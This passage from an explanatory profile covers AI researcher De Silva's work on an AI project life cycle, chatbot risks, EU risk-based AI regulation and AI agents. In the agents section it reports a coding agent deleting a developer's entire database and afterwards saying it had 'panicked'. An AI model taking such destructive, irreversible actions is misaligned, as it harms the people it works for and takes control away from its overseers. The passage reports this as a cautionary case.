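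More recent work uses generative AI. In 2024 De Silva and Weranja Ranasinghe, one of the Austin Hospital researchers on the forum studies, were co-authors of a paper on health care chatbots that use retrieval-augmented generation. A 2025 paper by Ashan Dhananjaya, De Silva and others presents bedside AI agents that detect sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and coach people to sleep better. Researchers can check the detection against a sleep clinic's diagnosis, but to judge the coaching they would have to follow users for weeks and see whether their sleep improved.

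### The AI life cycle

De Silva and Alahakoon drew on this applied work for a general guide to running an AI project. Many organisations were adapting older methods such as CRISP-DM, a six-phase data mining process from around 2000. The two researchers thought these methods gave too little attention to ethics, reused models and the skills a team needs. Their 2021 paper, *An Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle*, proposed 17 stages and put ethics guidelines in the same stage as the search for suitable algorithms. The journal version a year later has 19 because it makes ethics a separate stage and adds a review after deployment. It also adds a risk assessment before the first stage.

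The stages fall into three phases. A senior scientist designs the project, a more junior one develops the model, and an engineer deploys it. The table shows the 2022 version applied to the AI co-facilitator.

| Stage | Task | The co-facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | Assess risks to privacy, security, trust, usability and society | Therapists' fear of liability belongs here, but came up in the trial |
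| 1 | Define the problem | Therapists miss distress in a fast text chat |
| 2 | Review ethics and law | A hospital research ethics board approved the study in 2019 |
| 3 | Look for existing methods and models | The team adapted PRIME |
| 4–7 | Prepare, explore, supplement and clean the data | 80,000 messages with identifying details masked |
| 8–13 | Build, compare and explain models | Five classifiers for cohesion, of which the team kept three |
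| 14–15 | Measure running costs and wider risks, then deploy to a small group | Hidden runs in three groups, then beta tests in ten |
| 16 | Review the project after deployment | Therapists' focus group |
| 17–19 | Run at scale, automate and monitor | Beyond the scope of the trial |

De Silva and Alahakoon address ethics at several stages. They want professional ethicists to carry out the stage 2 review, because the AI team's skills are mainly technical, and they want the people a system will affect to help design it. At stage 15 the team lists the risks again, because the model now connects to other systems. At stage 16 a panel or regulator may examine the whole project.

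Two exceptions weaken this. De Silva and Alahakoon write that a project may not need an ethicist if it repeats an established use of AI, such as credit scoring. But a mature method can still treat a new group of customers unfairly, and their own preliminary assessment calls for local checks even when a technology is well established elsewhere. They also consider the stage 14 measures, which include privacy, robustness and ethical implications, "not critical" for a model with a small audience. But a missed warning could matter a great deal in a cancer support group, which has at most ten members.

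Stage 18, called hyperautomation, would let the system act on its own output. The co-facilitator could then email resources to patients without a therapist's involvement. The therapists in the Canadian trial, however, wanted a chance to edit those emails before they went out.

The last stage covers two ways a model can fail over time. If the data change and accuracy falls (drift), the team retrains the model on recent data. If the problem itself has changed (staleness), the team must repeat the whole cycle.

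De Silva and Alahakoon based the life cycle on more than ten years of experience at CDAC. They did not compare projects that followed it with projects that did not, so it is best read as a detailed checklist from practitioners. They acknowledge that it may not suit fields with special regulations, and that many projects will need only some of the stages.

### Named partners and grants

The de Souza Institute is the best-documented outside partner. The PRIME study had co-authors from Austin Hospital and from North Bristol NHS Trust in England, but that does not show that either used the system.

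Industrial partners are harder to identify. *Research Grants*, an online list of one researcher's funding, includes a 2017 Australian Federal Government Innovation Grant with Alahakoon and De Silva for an "Adaptive Practical Smart Picking System". Picking usually means collecting the goods for an order from warehouse shelves. The list doesn't give the amount or name a company.

A 2025 review of how AI can help manage data centre networks may reflect another industry link. Three of its eight authors, Pearlie Zhang, Richard Ellerbrock and Sean Rinas, appear on no other paper in De Silva's dblp list. That would fit people who work for a company, but the list does not give their employers, so it cannot confirm a partnership.

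## Views on regulation, AI literacy and the risks of generative AI

De Silva has written about the risks of AI in research papers and in articles for The Conversation, where academics comment on the news for general readers. The articles are a better guide to De Silva's own opinions because the papers have several authors. La Trobe University lists one of the articles in *La Trobe opinions*, where it describes such pieces as the views of academics and not official university policy. Throughout the articles, De Silva complains that the public knows too little about how AI works and that developers disclose too little about their products.

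### Human-like chatbots

In August 2023, My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, appeared to post a video of a wall and ceiling. Some users thought it showed their own room, and the chatbot stopped responding when they asked whether it had become sentient. According to 9to5Mac's *Snapchat AI went rogue* (2023), the company blamed a glitch. Snapchat had launched the ChatGPT-powered chatbot that February with a warning that it was prone to "hallucination", or making things up.

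De Silva responded the same week in *Snapchat's creepy AI blunder reminds us that chatbots aren't people*, an article in The Conversation. The article lists an AI error, a cyberattack and an ordinary operational mistake as possible causes of the post. De Silva was more concerned by how quickly some users assumed the chatbot was sentient, and thought a crash course in AI literacy could have prevented the confusion.

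Such a course would presumably cover what the article explains. A language model only predicts what comes next in a text, and developers fine-tune it with human feedback, often from poorly paid workers, which is why it can hold a seemingly human conversation. This doesn't explain a picture of a ceiling, but someone who knows it has less reason to take fluent replies as a sign of a mind and more reason to suspect a software fault.

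De Silva also warned in the article about chatbot design. He cited a study that linked giving chatbots a personality to more engagement, which may turn into psychological dependence over time. Google was then building a "personal life coach", although its own safety experts had warned that people who took life advice from AI could suffer "diminished health and wellbeing". De Silva thought people with psychological conditions were especially at risk, and gave two examples from that year: a Belgian man's suicide, which people attributed to his conversations with a chatbot about climate change, and harmful advice that a chatbot named Tessa gave through an eating disorder helpline.

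De Silva also saw benefits in human-like chatbots. In another study, stressed participants were more likely to see such a chatbot as competent, which made it more likely to reduce their stress. CDAC had itself released one, the mental health app Bunji. According to the article, returning to plain, factual chatbots would come "at the expense of engagement and innovation".

That objection is the weakest part of the argument. According to the article, dependence develops through engagement, so losing some engagement could benefit the users most at risk. AI literacy can correct the belief that a chatbot is sentient, but a lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot while knowing that it is software. The developer has more control over that risk than the user because the developer decides how human the chatbot seems.

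De Silva criticised developers for leaving users responsible for using chatbots safely. The article, which TechCentral republished in full, points out that companies released ChatGPT and similar chatbots as "research previews" with disclaimers to that effect. Australian businesses had no legal duty to tell customers that they were talking to a chatbot. California had a "bot bill" on disclosure, but legal experts had found gaps in it.

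De Silva saw the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, as a way forward that combined moderate regulation with education. He warned in the article that too much regulation could hold back innovation. He also called for mandatory AI literacy in schools, universities and organisations, and for free teaching open to the public.

### AI literacy in universities

De Silva was already working on the university part of that proposal. A 2023 paper by De Silva and colleagues offered guidelines on ChatGPT and academic integrity, as universities were working out how to respond to students who could have a chatbot write their essays. In 2024 De Silva, Issadeen and others published the paper on a university module that put AI literacy into the curriculum.

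De Silva and El-Ayoubi's guide gives academics practical advice on three ways to use ChatGPT and similar tools to develop and improve research. Times Higher Education includes it in a collection on generative AI for researchers. The collection's introduction suggests using the tools to refine research questions, validate findings and expose flaws in a study. It also reports that some researchers let AI assign tasks to their team and track progress, which it compares to having a research manager.

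Encouraging researchers to use ChatGPT is compatible with restricting it in student assessment. A chatbot that writes a student's essay defeats the purpose of the essay, which is to show what the student can do, but one that finds a flaw in a research method helps the project produce a reliable result. The researcher still has to recognise when the chatbot is wrong, and a language model can produce a convincing criticism of a sound method as easily as of a bad one. Using it to validate findings is therefore riskier than using it to suggest research questions, because mistakes in validation are usually harder to spot than bad questions.

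The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 also covered AI literacy, though less broadly than De Silva had proposed. It required organisations that provide or use AI systems to make sure their staff understood those systems well enough, but it did not require schools to teach the subject.

### The limits of risk-based regulation

De Silva's main research paper on AI law appeared in 2025 in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. Ballot Jones, Thornton and De Silva (2025), in *Limitations of risk-based artificial intelligence regulation*, criticise the model behind the AI Act. Risk-based regulation sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. The Act has four levels:

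| Level of risk | Main rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Banned | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour |
| High | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | Software that screens job applicants |
| Limited | People must know they are dealing with AI | A customer service chatbot |
| Minimal | Almost no new duties | A spam filter |

The EU settled on this model early. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* traces it through the Act's preparatory documents, including a European Commission white paper that proposed mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications, to keep the law "focused and proportionate".

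Ballot Jones and colleagues approach the model through structuration theory, which the British sociologist Anthony Giddens developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The theory holds that people's actions and social structures, including rules, institutions and shared habits, shape each other. Structures limit what people can do, but they last only because people keep acting on them, and they change when people act differently. Language is the standard example, since speakers follow its grammar and, by speaking, both preserve and gradually alter it.

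The same loop can occur with AI. Suppose a company buys software to screen job applicants. Applicants learn which phrases help them pass and rewrite their CVs, and recruiters stop reading the applications the software rejects. The company then trains the next version on the people it hired, whom the first version helped to choose. After a few years, the software has changed what counts as a good applicant without anyone deciding to change it.

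This is a problem for a law that assigns risk by type of use. Harm that comes from how people and institutions adapt to a system may not be visible when a regulator classifies the system, and may not be caused by any single product. Under the Act, a companion chatbot such as My AI usually falls in the limited-risk category, where the main requirement is to tell people that it is a machine, unless it manipulates them in a harmful way. But the dependence that De Silva described in 2023 builds up over months of use, and disclosure does little to prevent it.

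The best argument for risk-based law is that the alternatives are worse. A single set of rules for all AI would either burden the maker of a spam filter with paperwork meant for hiring software or regulate hiring software too lightly. Sorting by risk also lets a regulator with few inspectors concentrate on the systems most likely to hurt people. Ebers, a legal scholar at the University of Tartu in Estonia, defends the approach in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* because it avoids over-regulation and keeps the law proportionate. Ebers agrees that the Act has faults, but for nearly the opposite reason. Ebers argues that important provisions are not truly risk-based, and that the Act already contains the tools to correct them.

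Those tools address part of the structuration argument. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep reassessing risks while the systems are in use, and the Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list. The hiring software's provider would therefore have to review it repeatedly. The chatbot is harder to deal with, because providers of systems in lower categories have no duty of continuous review, and the Commission can extend the list only within areas the Act already names.

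The meaning of "truly risk-based" is also somewhat unclear. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) compares EU food safety rules with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's supervision of banks and insurers. It finds that scholars and officials do not agree on a definition, and use the term for any system in which risk analysis and categories inform decisions. If so, Ebers's standard is one of several versions of the model, and other versions need not share any fault in the AI Act's version.

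The structuration argument is most persuasive as a case for adding to risk-based law. *A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* proposes a way to complement the Act's risk levels by considering how far AI disrupts society. De Silva's other work also gives no reason to abandon risk assessment. De Silva and Alahakoon's AI life cycle includes more than one risk assessment, which fits structuration theory better than a single classification at the outset.

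### AI agents

By July 2025 De Silva had turned from chatbots to AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with some autonomy. *AI agents are here*, published in The Conversation on 28 July, describes them as the third phase of generative AI, after chatbots and then assistants that carry out tasks under human instruction. Agents can also use tools such as web browsers and payment systems, and several can plan and divide up work together. The launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which combined the company's web-browsing agent with its research tool, prompted the article.

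De Silva names technological displacement as the main risk "at present". Agents may replace workers in many sectors and speed up the decline of entry-level white-collar jobs. Users may also rely on agents too much and hand over thinking they should do themselves. Hallucinations, cyberattacks and compounding errors can divert an unsupervised agent from its goal and cause harm. The article also mentions energy use, which will affect what agents cost to run.

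Compounding errors are a problem for agents because each step builds on the last. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but about a 37% chance of completing a hundred. An agent may also act on its own mistake long before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot's user sees each answer before asking the next question.

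The article's examples show agents failing at work more clearly than they show agents replacing workers. In Anthropic's Project Vend, an agent running a staff vending machine as a small business hallucinated and filled the fridge with tungsten cubes. A coding agent deleted a developer's entire database and later gave the explanation that it had "panicked". The evidence of savings is modest. The Australian telecoms company Telstra said that meeting summaries and drafts from Microsoft's Copilot saved staff an average of one or two hours a week, about 3% to 5% of a 38-hour week, and Copilot was mostly working as an assistant rather than an agent. The claim that agents would displace workers was therefore more a forecast about better agents than a finding about those of 2025.

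De Silva was more sceptical of OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT agent was "high risk" because it might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The ScienceAlert version of the article says that the company "has not published the data behind this claim", which makes it difficult to judge. This overstates the problem, because *ChatGPT agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), published when the product launched eleven days before the article, includes results from several biology tests. It also says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was treating it as "High capability" as a precaution. De Silva still had a point about verification, because some of the tests used questions that OpenAI had not released, so outsiders could not repeat them.

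The article nonetheless encourages readers to learn the strengths and limits of agents by using them, and perhaps by building them. For most people it suggests Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which has built-in safeguards. More ambitious readers can build an agent with five lines of code in LangChain, a programming framework. This is the hands-on form of the AI literacy De Silva called for in 2023. It is riskier than a lesson on chatbots because a beginner's agent may be able to delete files or spend money, and the article doesn't explain how to limit what the agent can do.

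There is no known public statement by De Silva on AI takeover, or on whether humans could lose control of advanced AI.
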